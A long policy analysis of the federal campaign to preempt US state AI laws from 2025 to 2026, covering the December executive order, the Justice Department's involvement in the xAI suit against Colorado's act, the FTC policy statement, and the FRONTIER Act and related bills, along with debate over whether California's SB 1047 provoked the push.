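The leak set off a quarrel among Republicans. Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas had already spoken out against the revived push. The National Education Policy Center attributes the pause that followed to objections from Sanders, Spencer Cox of Utah and Glenn Youngkin of Virginia. According to DLA Piper (2025), the order resurfaced on 8 December, when Trump and Sacks posted that it would be signed within days.

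The White House then asked several Republican governors what kind of order Trump could sign, according to Axios' *MAGA scrambles to influence Trump's AI executive order* (2025). Conservatives who distrusted the technology companies circulated two drafts. One made "human flourishing" the main aim of AI policy and set up a working group of federal and state officials. The other was aimed only at "woke state AI laws", meaning laws its drafters thought discriminated by race or sex. Wes Hodges of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, thought the second draft was appropriately targeted and called it "extreme" to strike down every state AI law because of "a few bad apples".

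People inside the White House were also quarreling over power. Nguyen reported in *The far right is mobilizing against Trump AI czar David Sacks* that Washington insiders saw the leaked draft as an attempt to gather AI policy under Sacks and shut out the White House science office. The final text replaced the director of legislative affairs with the president's science adviser as joint author of the bill that the White House was to send to Congress. That change suggests someone edited the draft in response to complaints.

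### The two texts compared

The table compares the leaked draft with the signed order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025).

| Subject | Draft, 19 November | Signed order, 11 December |
|---|---|---|
| Title | *Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy* | *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* |
| Number of state laws | "Over 1,000 AI bills" | No count of bills; "50 different regulatory regimes" |
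| California | A "complex and burdensome" law resting on a "purely speculative suspicion" of catastrophic risk | Not mentioned |
| Colorado | May force models to "embed DEI" and give false results | May force models to give false results; an example of "ideological bias" |
| Who is to blame | Proponents of "fear-based regulatory capture" | Not mentioned |
| Reach of state laws | The strictest states would dictate national policy | Some laws "impermissibly regulate beyond State borders" |
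| Task force (section 3) | Sue over state AI laws | Sue over state AI laws inconsistent with the order's policy |
| Review of state laws (section 4) | List laws that alter "truthful outputs" or unconstitutionally compel disclosure | The same, and may also list laws that promote innovation |
| Federal disclosure standard (section 6) | Consider one that preempts state laws | The same |
| Deception (section 7) | Explain when federal law preempts state laws that alter "truthful outputs" | The same |
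| Bill for Congress (section 8) | Preempt conflicting state laws | The same, except for child safety, data centres, states' own use of AI and "other topics" |

DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion, a frequent target of the Trump administration.

Most of the changes are in the section on the order's purpose, which gives reasons but no instructions. The narrower wording in section 3 makes little practical difference because the policy it refers to is a "minimally burdensome" national framework. The government could argue that almost any state law that costs companies money is inconsistent with that policy.

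The exemptions in section 8 protect less than they appear to, because they apply only to the bill that officials were to write for Congress. Nothing in the order stops the task force from suing over a child safety law. Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* makes the same point about the purpose section's new sentence on protecting children and copyright, and reads that sentence as an attempt to reassure critics.

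### Which laws the instructions reach

Section 4 directed the Commerce Department to list state laws that may unconstitutionally compel AI developers or deployers "to disclose or report information". Section 6 directed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national "reporting and disclosure standard for AI models" that would displace conflicting state laws. SB 53 consists mostly of duties to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. The deleted passage called it a "disclosure and reporting law", which is nearly the heading of section 6. This shows that the drafters had SB 53 in mind when they wrote the section 6 instruction, which the final order kept word for word. Bullock, reading the draft, also presumed that section 6 referred to SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

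Section 4 is less specific. Its disclosure clause would also cover the Colorado act, which requires deployers, the businesses that use AI, to notify the people affected, among other duties. SB 53 puts no duties on deployers as such. Section 6 covers only standards for "AI models" and fits the frontier laws better.

Bullock knew of no authority that would let the FCC impose such a standard, and cited a strong supporter of preemption who thought the agency's existing powers did not extend that far. The drafters included section 6 anyway. Perhaps they wanted some answer to the frontier laws even if it was legally weak, or hoped Congress would use the FCC's proposal as a draft. They were considering a federal disclosure rule for AI models, which is milder than abolishing such rules altogether.

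The clauses on "truthful outputs" in sections 4 and 7 are about laws like Colorado's. Suppose a bank's model predicts that applicants from one group will default more often, and the bank adjusts the scores because a state law forbids differential impact. The administration's theory treats the original scores as true and the adjusted ones as false. Under that theory, the federal ban on deceptive business practices would override a state law that requires the adjustment. Bullock thought the argument was new. Alexei Klestoff, a lawyer whom Duball interviewed, noted that the drafters hardly explained how any state law requires false outputs. The theory can't be used against SB 53, which does not regulate what a model's answers say.

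The funding threats in section 5 depend largely on the Commerce Department's list, so they could reach states with either kind of law.

### What Trump and Sacks said at the signing

Tech Policy Press reported that at the ceremony Trump added Illinois to California and New York as places where companies should not have to go, and called Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, "a totally unreasonable person". He said that if companies needed "50 different approvals from 50 different states", "you could forget it". SB 53 and the Colorado act do not require a company to get the state's approval before releasing or using an AI system, and the RAISE Act did not either.

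Sacks brought back the number that the editors had deleted, saying that more than 1,000 bills were going through state legislatures, over 100 had passed, and a quarter were in California, New York and Illinois. He promised that the administration would not push back on children's safety laws. In a television interview the next day, reported by Insurance Journal (2025), he complained of "fifty different states running in fifty different directions". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the matter "pass/fail versus China".

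None of these remarks, as reported, mentions SB 53, the Colorado act or catastrophic risk. Trump and Sacks named three states, all of which had a frontier law or bill. Neither man is reported to have named Colorado, whose law is the only one mentioned in the order. The three states are also Democratic, and Trump's remark about Pritzker suggests that he was thinking about party at least as much as policy.

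### Why the passage on California disappeared

No official is known to have explained the cut. Sacks or an aide may well have put a private quarrel into the first version through the sentence about regulatory capture, which others then removed. But the change as a whole is weak evidence that frontier laws mattered less to the White House than the draft suggested, because the instructions aimed at disclosure laws did not change. The editors also deleted the figure of a thousand bills, which Sacks then repeated beside the president, so a deletion did not necessarily mean that the White House had stopped caring about the subject.

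Another possibility is that the White House wanted to keep the support of Republicans who favoured AI safeguards. The timing fits this explanation, since the change came after the governors objected and the White House asked some of them for advice. Gibson Dunn's *President Trump Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025) attributes the new exemptions to "intense pressure" from Republican-controlled states such as Florida. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist and one of the order's critics on the right, wanted AI laboratories to pause their pursuit of superintelligence. He could easily have attacked an order that dismissed catastrophic risk as speculation, while most Republicans could support an attack on Colorado's discrimination law. The final purpose section, with Colorado as its only example, comes close to what the drafters of the "woke" version wanted.

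But the populists got little, and if the cut was a concession, Sacks gave up only a few sentences. Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025) called their attempt to shape the order "failed", and Bannon told the outlet that Sacks had misled the president. The governors had mostly talked about children, jobs and states' rights, and section 8 does not exempt frontier safety laws.

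Legal caution explains the details of the edit better. A federal court hearing a commerce clause case might ask whether a law's burden on trade clearly exceeds its local benefits. Bullock argues that whether frontier laws bring much safety is a policy judgement, and that the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* leaves such judgements mostly to voters and their representatives. If the president had called the risk "purely speculative", a lawsuit would have looked like that kind of policy disagreement. The signed text instead includes the complaint that some state laws regulate beyond their borders, a recognised legal argument that Thierer had been making against SB 1047 since the spring. The passage on Colorado was worth keeping because the theory in section 7 needs a law that forces models to give false results, and California's law did not fit that description.

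Even so, lawyers could have kept SB 53 as an example of a state regulating beyond its borders. Leaving it out avoided an argument with companies that had praised the law and with Republicans worried about AI. Legal and political reasons both favored the cut, and the two texts alone can't show how much each mattered.

The White House's later conduct suggests it still objected to state frontier laws. In February 2026 it sent Utah a memo about HB 286, a Republican's bill that would have required large frontier developers to publish safety and child protection plans. According to Roll Call's *State politics color reception to Trump’s AI ‘framework’ order* (2026), the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and called it "unfixable". The one-page memo gave no legal reason.

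## Which state laws were challenged in 2026

In February 2026 the White House wrote to Utah's legislature to oppose a frontier AI bill, HB 286. In April the Justice Department challenged Colorado's AI law, the first time it had gone to court against a state AI law. Lawsuits and bills take up officials' time and put their credibility at risk, so the laws they chose to attack are better evidence of what they wanted to stop than most of their speeches. This evidence is limited, though, because lawyers choose laws they can beat, a congressman drafting a bill with the other party asks for what that party can accept, and priorities changed between 2025 and 2026.

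### The list that did not appear

The December order should have produced direct evidence, because it told the Commerce Department to publish an evaluation of state AI laws by 11 March and name the "onerous" ones, which the Justice Department could then challenge. Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026) noted that the list might extend beyond the Colorado act to SB 53, the RAISE Act and California's training-data law, AB 2013.

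Commerce missed the deadline. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported on 24 April that the department had produced neither the list nor the rules tying broadband money to state AI laws. In March, the Commerce agency that runs the broadband programme had asked for more time to review the many comments it had received on how states could spend the remaining $21 billion, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026).

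In a Washington Legal Foundation commentary published on 22 June (WLF, 2026), Andy Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, wrote that Commerce had still issued neither document. Jung was a little out of date, since he expected Governor Polis to sign a rewrite of the Colorado act that Polis had signed five weeks earlier, but later reports agree with him about the list. On 29 November, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) gave the year's main attempts to override state AI laws as an executive order, a framework and a proposed agency statement, and mentioned no list. The broadband agency decided in September how to spend some of the $21 billion, but Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026) reported that further guidance would have to wait.

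The delay probably helped the frontier laws most, because the instruction that fits SB 53 best is the one to the Federal Communications Commission, whose 90 days to act begin only when Commerce publishes the list. The commission's inaction is therefore very weak evidence of whether the White House still wanted to override SB 53.

### The lawsuit against Colorado

The Justice Department set up its AI Litigation Task Force on 9 January but had filed no suits by March, partly because Commerce was supposed to name the laws first under the order. On 9 April, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, in federal court. The department moved to join the suit on xAI's side on 24 April, without waiting for Commerce's list. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) called this the department's first intervention in a case against state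 AI regulation.

xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) makes four constitutional arguments against the Colorado act. The first is that the act violates the First Amendment by forcing xAI to change what its model, Grok, tells users. The second is that it breaches the dormant commerce clause by regulating conduct outside Colorado, because it applies wherever an AI system affects a Colorado resident. The third is that terms such as "algorithmic discrimination" are unconstitutionally vague. The fourth is that the act violates the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection because it exempts uses of AI meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination", which xAI says favours some kinds of unequal treatment over others.

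The federal government relied on the equal protection argument. In its announcement, the Justice Department (2026) objected both to the exemption and to the duty to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups. Harmeet Dhillon, who heads its Civil Rights Division, condemned laws that make companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology". Another official, Brett Shumate, said laws like Colorado's "force AI models to produce false results", a claim almost identical to the one in the December order about the Colorado act. These objections could not apply to SB 53, which sets no rules about how AI treats people of different races or sexes.

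On 27 April a magistrate judge paused enforcement of the act. Jung counted this as the task force's first victory in court, but the US District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) shows that the judge was acting on a joint motion for a temporary stay. No judge had ruled on any of xAI's arguments. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) explains that the stay protects companies from penalties and investigations until two weeks after the court decides whether to block the law. That decision may be a long way off. According to The Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026), xAI has until 28 days after Colorado adopts its final regulations to ask for an injunction, and in November the state was still writing them.

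The Colorado act was unusually easy to attack. Colorado's own officials had criticised it for two years, and xAI quoted them at length, including Polis's signing letter and Weiser's remark in August 2025 that the bill was "really problematic". The legislature had postponed the act's duties from February to 30 June 2026, so they were less than twelve weeks away when xAI sued, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The department also had a company willing to sue, which Jung thought important because the department would face more difficulty in cases it brought alone.

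The suit confirms that the administration objected to the Colorado act, which was already clear from the order. It is much weaker evidence that the administration objected to the act more than to the frontier laws, because someone else chose which law to challenge and when, and the department decided only whether to join.

The company's choice of which law to challenge may be more telling. It trains frontier models, so one would expect it to resent SB 53, yet it fought a law about decisions such as hiring and lending. The legal position matters here too. The company stressed that it had no offices in Colorado, but it could hardly have made a similar argument against California, because its main place of business is Palo Alto.

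### The rewrite and the Federal Trade Commission

Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. From 1 January 2027, developers must give the businesses that use their systems technical documents on intended uses, training data and known limitations. When a covered decision goes against someone, the business must explain the technology's role in plain language within 30 days. The person can also ask for a human to reconsider the decision, as far as is commercially reasonable. The Electronic Privacy Information Center complained that the new law drops many of the old one's safety and testing requirements.

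The lawsuit may have hurried the legislature. In its complaint of 9 April, xAI noted that nobody had introduced an amending bill in a session that would end in the second week of May, and five weeks later Colorado had a new law. But a rewrite was likely in 2026 even without the suit. Polis had wanted changes since 2024, the act was due to take effect in June, and legislators had tried to fix it at a special session in August 2025 but only delayed it.

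On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, voted 2–0 to seek comments on a policy statement that the December order had told it to write by March. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) describes the FTC's reasoning, which expands on the order's theory about "truthful outputs". The FTC argues that AI companies have led people to expect accurate answers, so a company that secretly steers its system towards some other aim deceives its users, and federal law overrides a state law that requires such steering.

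The theory is weak because it depends on companies adjusting results secretly. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and it adjusts the rankings so that they do not disadvantage women. If it tells every employer this on the results page, no employer is deceived, and the company can obey both the state and federal laws. The FTC accepts that a company can avoid liability by being open about its aims, though it warns that a line buried in the terms of service may not be enough. The FTC could still argue that the state law interferes with the federal one by pushing companies to make adjustments that are hard to explain fully. EPIC told the FTC that the agency had no authority to preempt state law at all.

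The FTC (2026) used the Colorado act as its example of a law that appears to coerce companies into altering their models' output. Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had already repealed those rules. But Arnold & Porter explain that the commission also objected to the replacement, because it may leave AI companies liable when their customers use a product in a discriminatory way. The commission therefore objects to more than the paperwork that business groups complained about in 2024 and 2025.

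The FTC's choice of example is weak evidence of federal priorities in July, because the order had already limited the agency to laws that change what models tell users, and the frontier laws do not do this.

### A letter to Utah and no suit against California

HB 286, the bill that the White House called "unfixable", was closely related to SB 53. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), it would have covered developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties falling on those with revenue of at least $500 million. Those developers would have had to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. Employees who exposed dangers would have gained a right to sue. The bill went further than SB 53 by requiring child protection plans for chatbots with a million monthly users that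 minors could foreseeably reach.

Doug Fiefia, a Republican who had worked at Google, sponsored the bill. A House committee approved it without a dissenting vote. On 12 February the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent its letter to the Republican majority leader of the state Senate, and the bill died there. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia said at a panel in December that he had withdrawn the bill and would bring it back in the next session.

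The White House letter against Fiefia's bill in Utah is the clearest case in 2026 of the White House opposing a frontier measure. Sacks had promised at the signing of the December order that the administration would not push back on child safety laws, but the bill's child protection plans did not save it. If the White House had objected only to one part, such as the safety plans or the incident reports, it could have asked Fiefia to change it. The White House wrote that the bill "goes against the Administration's AI Agenda", according to Roll Call, which could refer to its view of frontier regulation or of state AI laws in general. Axios reported that the White House was intervening against various AI bills in Republican states, which gives the second reading some support. A letter from Trump's staff could sway Republicans in Utah, but the Democrats who run the legislatures in California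 and New York had no reason to heed one.

No federal suit against SB 53 or the RAISE Act appears in accounts of the order's enforcement through November 2026, and without a Commerce list, no official document named them as onerous. The RAISE Act does not apply until 2027, but SB 53 has applied since January 2026, so its start date cannot explain why the government did not challenge it. The reason may be that SB 53 is hard to challenge in court. The equal protection argument does not apply to it, and many of the companies it covers are in California, which weakens any argument that it regulates beyond the state's borders. The strongest remaining argument is probably that a state may not force companies to publish their safety plans, an argument the December order anticipated in its clause on compelled disclosure. The government would also need a company to do what xAI did, and several of the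 largest developers had praised the law.

Mondaq's *AI* (2026) reported in August that Illinois had become the first state to require independent audits of frontier models, a duty that California had dropped after the veto of SB 1047. Levy's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* (2026) found state legislators retreating from broad bills on bias while continuing with narrower ones, including rules on preventing an AI catastrophe. The absence of a suit could mean that the administration no longer objected to frontier laws, or that it objected but had no good case. The bills in Congress are better evidence, because Congress can override a state law without having to show that it is unconstitutional.

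### What the federal proposals would override

On 20 March the White House published a four-page framework for a federal law. It asked Congress to "preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens", as quoted by Jung. That phrase could cover the Colorado act or SB 53, depending on who judges the burden. Axios called the framework more a list of priorities than a plan.

Senator Blackburn, who had helped defeat the moratorium, released her own draft in the same month. According to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* (2026), her bill would override state laws only where they conflict with it. It would also require providers of "high-risk" AI systems to undergo audits for discrimination against political views. The Colorado act had also used the term "high-risk" for the systems it covered.

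On 4 June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the first detailed bipartisan proposal, a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. For three years it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still have regulated how people use AI, and their general laws would still have applied. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office named the affected laws as the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, AB 2013, and part of a California law on labelling AI-generated content. Her office said the frontier laws would be "federalized", with state attorneys general still able to enforce the standards.

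The draft would have replaced the frontier laws with a stricter federal one. Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) cites lawyers at DLA Piper who thought the draft's rules drew on the state laws it would displace. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish a safety framework, as under SB 53, and hire licensed auditors every six months. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, whereas the final RAISE Act caps the penalty for a first violation at $1 million in total. The federal transparency and audit duties would have expired after three years along with the freeze on state laws, unless Congress renewed them.

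Many people who wanted AI regulated still opposed the draft. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation said it would turn the existing minimum into a maximum. On 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states, including Fiefia, wrote against the freeze. They predicted that technology companies would use it to get other state laws struck down in court. Anthropic argued that any preemption should be "construed narrowly", with doubtful cases decided in favor of the states.

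Obernolte and Trahan then divided the draft into eleven bills so that each could go to the committee responsible for its subject (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The frontier rules became the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), introduced on 23 July. Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. SB 53 and the RAISE Act consist largely of risk transparency and incident reporting duties, and Illinois had just legislated on outside audits. The bill would not affect general state laws, state rules for businesses and people who use AI, protections for minors, or states' own purchasing. "New" could mean duties that states adopt after the federal act, or any duties beyond those in it. The first reading would leave the existing frontier laws in place, while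 the second could override them where they go beyond the federal act.

| Federal measure | State laws it would override | Frontier laws | Colorado's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Nearly all laws specific to AI, for ten years | Stopped | Stopped |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws on developing AI models, for three years | Replaced by federal rules | Mostly left alone |
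| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting | Main duties at risk | Mostly left alone |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Laws in the same areas that are weaker than the federal act | Stronger ones stand | Mostly left alone |

Colorado's new law requires developers to document their systems' known limitations, and a court might treat that as a duty of risk transparency. But all three of the 2026 texts would leave the law's duties on lenders and employers in place.

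### The November revision

On 19 November, after Democrats had won both houses of Congress, Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that uses floor preemption, which would override only state laws weaker than the federal act. If the act gave developers ten days to report a serious incident, it would override California's 15-day limit but not New York's 72-hour limit. A version that barred any further state duties could override New York's limit too.

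It will not always be obvious whether the state or federal law is stronger. A state might require audits more often than the federal act but allow more time to report incidents. A court could compare the two laws as a whole, or compare them duty by duty and keep only the state's audit rule. Broadband Breakfast noted at the end of November that Trahan had not released the full text, which might settle the question. A federal floor would also give companies less of what they had asked for, since the strictest states could still set different rules.

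The change reflects the election and the wishes of Trahan's party far more than the wishes of the people behind the 2025 push. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. The June and July texts are better evidence of what Obernolte, a leading backer of the moratorium, still wanted to override, though he wrote them while bargaining with a Democrat.

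### Whether the aim moved

Federal officials worked against state discrimination laws and frontier laws at the same time in 2026, rather than moving from the first to the second. The White House opposed Utah's frontier bill in February, the Justice Department joined the case over Colorado's discrimination law in April, and the draft that would displace the frontier laws came out in June. The FTC returned to Colorado on 1 July, three weeks before Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act.

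The division between institutions is much clearer, with the courts and the FTC dealing with the discrimination law and the most developed bill in Congress dealing with the frontier laws. Jung described the administration as moving its whole effort from lawsuits to Congress, since a suit can attack only one law at a time. That fairly describes the March framework, but the Justice Department's case against Colorado came a month later, and the lawsuits and the legislation had different targets.

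Legal convenience explains much of this. The diversity exemption gave the government a constitutional argument against Colorado that it lacked against California. In Congress, frontier laws were the easier target, because Democrats were unlikely to vote to remove a civil rights protection but some would accept a strict federal safety law in place of several state ones. Frontier rules were also easier to define, as Thierer had argued in April 2025. Obernolte had defended a ban on both kinds of law in 2025, when he needed only Republican votes. His narrower 2026 bill may reflect what a Democrat would sign on to rather than which laws he most disliked.

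The people involved also had different aims. Dhillon's division enforces civil rights law, and its complaint about "woke" AI did not depend on the existence of frontier bills. Trahan wanted federal rules for the most powerful models, and Sacks had reportedly refused to trade such rules for preemption in late 2025. Trump's position on frontier AI had also changed. In a leaked draft from November 2025, his staff had dismissed California's concern about catastrophic risk as speculation, but on 2 June 2026, two days before the Great American AI Act draft came out, he signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Some of the attention that Congress gave to frontier laws in 2026 therefore came from a new federal interest in regulating the same risks, an interest that had played almost no part in the House moratorium.

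## Whether the push would have come without the frontier bills

Few writers say outright that the campaign for state frontier bills brought on the federal push. Obsolete says it most plainly, calling SB 1047 probably a major inspiration for the push. Leicht's essay *The Night Before Preemption* (26 November 2025) traces today's AI politics to the fight over SB 1047, which united an unlikely mix of opponents who then stayed together. Leicht does not blame safety advocates for going to the states, and mostly regrets the feud that followed.

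The bills provoked the push in this way only if SB 1047 turned AI companies and investors against state law, they then asked Washington to override it, and Washington acted because they asked.

### How SB 1047 could have led to a federal ban

The fight over SB 1047 did organise its opponents. Andreessen Horowitz set up a website, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter that Californians could send to their representatives. The startup accelerator Y Combinator gathered startups behind a letter claiming that developers "could go to jail" for failing to foresee misuse, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. The reaction surprised Wiener, who admitted, "I did not appreciate how toxic the division is," according to Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*. In December 2024, more than two months after the veto,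 Andreessen Horowitz's Martin Casado was still calling the bill the worst of about 720 federal and state proposals because it made developers liable, Fortune (2024) reported.

Some opponents of SB 1047 went straight from fighting the bill to designing a federal response. Ball and Rozenshtein (2024), in *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation*, used it as their main example of a law that Congress should stop states from passing. They did not want Congress to wait to see how bad state laws became, because AI companies commit their money years in advance. Ball then helped write a draft federal bill, which one of its co-authors announced in From the New World's *Making SB 1047 Illegal*. Under the draft, courts would have presumed that a model's user, not its developer, was responsible for misuse.

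But these opponents objected to only one kind of state law. Ball and Rozenshtein thought states could reasonably differ on the use of AI in job searches, which the Colorado act covers. The draft bill left fraud, deepfakes and medical uses to the states, partly because its backers expected established industries to prefer the status quo and to fight any preemption of rules on how people use AI. In its letter to Wiener opposing SB 1047, OpenAI (2024) said that states had a role in addressing "potential bias in hiring" and deepfakes, and offered to work with legislators on such laws. The quarrel over SB 1047 therefore explains a campaign for narrow preemption much better than it explains the general ban the House passed.

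The narrow complaint could have led to the broad ban. In Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, Ball considered whether safety advocates would respond to the veto by allying with unions, actors and other critics of AI. Encode Justice, a co-sponsor of SB 1047, had already recruited more than a hundred members of the actors' union, some of whom dismissed the idea of catastrophic risk. An opponent who expected that alliance to grow would have had a reason to block every kind of state AI law at once. This is a guess about motives, and Ball's own proposals stayed narrow.

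The companies' requests to Washington in early 2025 mostly fit the frontier explanation. Google wanted a national framework for frontier models, and Andreessen Horowitz wanted a law against state restrictions on developing models. Meta asked more broadly for preemption of state laws that conflicted with the administration's agenda. Microsoft, which had not formally opposed SB 1047, and Anthropic did not mention preemption in their submissions. Obsolete, which compares the submissions, cites a Politico report from May that "nobody quite knows what to ask for". By June, however, a lobbyist for Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta was pushing for the moratorium, so a company that had not formally opposed SB 1047 could still support a ban on state laws once one was proposed.

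The weakest step in the argument is the claim that Washington acted because the companies asked. Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, calls the push industry-driven and finds that the moratorium closely matched the industry's demands. But the House text offered no federal rules in return for preemption, and most of the companies had not requested preemption on those terms. Obernolte had also wanted some form of preemption before they wrote their submissions. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit that lobbied against the moratorium, told Obsolete he thought its momentum came partly from the House task force's report of December 2024 but mostly from the White House's call for comments, which became a wishlist for industry. Although Van Beek had good reason to follow the fight over frontier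 bills, his quoted account does not mention SB 1047.

Several Democrats in Congress disliked SB 1047 as much as the companies did. Representative Zoe Lofgren of California began a letter to Wiener by noting that she rarely contacted the state legislature about its bills, according to the text published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024). Eight California Democrats then asked Newsom for a veto. If hostility to SB 1047 led to support for the moratorium, some of these Democrats should have backed it. Scott Peters, one of the eight, was open to preemption but objected to ten years of it, and two others later defended SB 53. Democrats had strong reasons to reject anything in Trump's budget bill, though, so their opposition is weaker evidence of their views on the moratorium than it would have been in a separate vote. A consultant to the moratorium's opponents told Obsolete that the companies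 had hurt themselves by using the budget bill, since it made it harder for national Democrats to speak against any AI regulation.

### Colorado and "woke AI"

Representative Gabe Evans in 2025 and the Justice Department's Harmeet Dhillon in 2026 both used the Colorado act as their main example of a bad state law. On this explanation, Colorado's sweeping law burdened ordinary businesses, conservatives came to see it as a way of forcing liberal ideas into software, and businesses and conservatives together persuaded Republicans to act before other states copied it.

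The Colorado act is in one respect a more plausible cause than SB 1047, since it was law and had a start date. But its model was already struggling. Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill in the spring of 2025, and Texas legislators cut theirs down before enacting it in June. In September, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) wrote in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, a Carnegie Endowment study, that Colorado's approach had not taken off elsewhere. This objection is weaker for May, when the House voted. Texas had not finished its bill, and legislators in nearly 20 states had taken up versions of the Colorado template, so a committee could reasonably have feared that other states would copy it.

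Businesses may also not have needed a federal ban to deal with Colorado, because the governor was on their side and the legislature was willing to postpone the act. National chains and software vendors would still have wanted protection in the other 49 states, and the Chamber of Commerce asked for it.

The complaint about "woke AI" is harder to date. The New Republic notes that Sacks often used the phrase, and it shaped the December order and the 2026 lawsuit. Obsolete's account of the summer describes a looser complaint, that "woke" states such as California and New York would impose their values on everyone else, which could cover frontier bills too. Erwin, in *The Senate misses its moment on AI*, written after the moratorium failed, mocked the harms in SB 1047 as coming from "the latest progressive therapist's handbook", although the bill defined them as mass casualties and very costly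 attacks. He also described a New York bill awaiting Hochul's signature, almost certainly the RAISE Act, as a measure against "bias". If supporters of preemption could describe frontier bills as woke regulation, the campaign against woke AI is not purely evidence of Colorado's importance.

### A thousand bills

Obernolte attributed his urgency to the number of state bills, and Frazier and Thierer put that number in their title. The number of bills can explain the federal push only if the bills differed enough to burden companies and that burden moved Congress.

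Most of the bills were narrow, as even some people who favoured a moratorium acknowledged. Gideon Lichfield, a former editor of *Wired*, was willing to support a moratorium on rules for AI developers, but called such rules a "tiny minority" of state proposals. In *Why Both Sides Are Right—and Wrong—About A Moratorium on State AI Laws* (2025), he compares most state bills to speed limits, which do not control what carmakers build.

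Frazier largely agreed. In Andreessen Horowitz's *Who Regulates AI?*, a conversation with the firm's policy staff after the summer of 2025, he said that the "vast majority" of the roughly 1,100 bills were narrow and dealt with matters that belong to the states. He objected to laws that reach AI developers, naming Colorado's act and, "depending on who you ask", SB 53.

Laws can also differ without conflicting. Obsolete's reporter asked supporters of the moratorium for two state AI laws that a company could not obey at once. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian think tank, replied that state bills contained 57 definitions of AI, but he gave no example of contradictory duties. Colorado's requirement to keep hiring data does not conflict with Californians' right to have their data deleted, because California's law lets a company keep data that another law requires it to keep.

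Differing laws can still be expensive. In Lawfare, Frazier and Thierer imagined a handful of states passing their own versions of the RAISE Act, so that a laboratory would have to find different auditors in different states, each measuring different things. Those few frontier laws would be enough to create that cost, even without the other 990 or so bills.

The number of state AI bills is more convincing as an explanation of the push's timing, because it was rising fast and Obernolte wanted to act before the states grew attached to their own laws.

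### One light rule, or none

Wiener blames the push on companies and the Republican leaders he says protect them, not on his own bills or Colorado's act. In an August 2024 interview quoted by Obsolete, he recalled that companies had warned of a patchwork before California passed its privacy law in 2018, and that Congress had still not passed a national one. He said the same companies that told states to leave a subject to Congress were "making it impossible for Congress" to act. Telecom and cable companies, he said, had done this with net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. In February 2026 he told a Washington conference that Republican leaders "just want to protect the companies that are helping them". Route Fifty's *California senator dings ‘ham handed’ approach to AI preemption* reports that he thought laws against sexual deepfakes were probably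 not their target, but does not report him naming the real one. Wiener has an interest in this explanation, because the main alternative blames him.

Supporters of preemption describe the same preference more kindly. Lehane argued on Fox News for "one rulebook" to keep the country ahead in AI. Erwin compared the moratorium to the Republican vote to overturn the federal waiver that lets California set stricter car emission rules, and wrote that either Congress or California would set the standard. According to Just Security, the industry argued early in the campaign that existing laws already covered the risks of AI. That argument applies equally to frontier bills, hiring laws and chatbot laws. In a reply to Frazier, Ball and Rozenshtein published by the Institute for Law & AI, the author expected all three to think the average AI bill "horrible", which would make their objections to SB 1047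 and the RAISE Act part of a low opinion of AI legislation in general.

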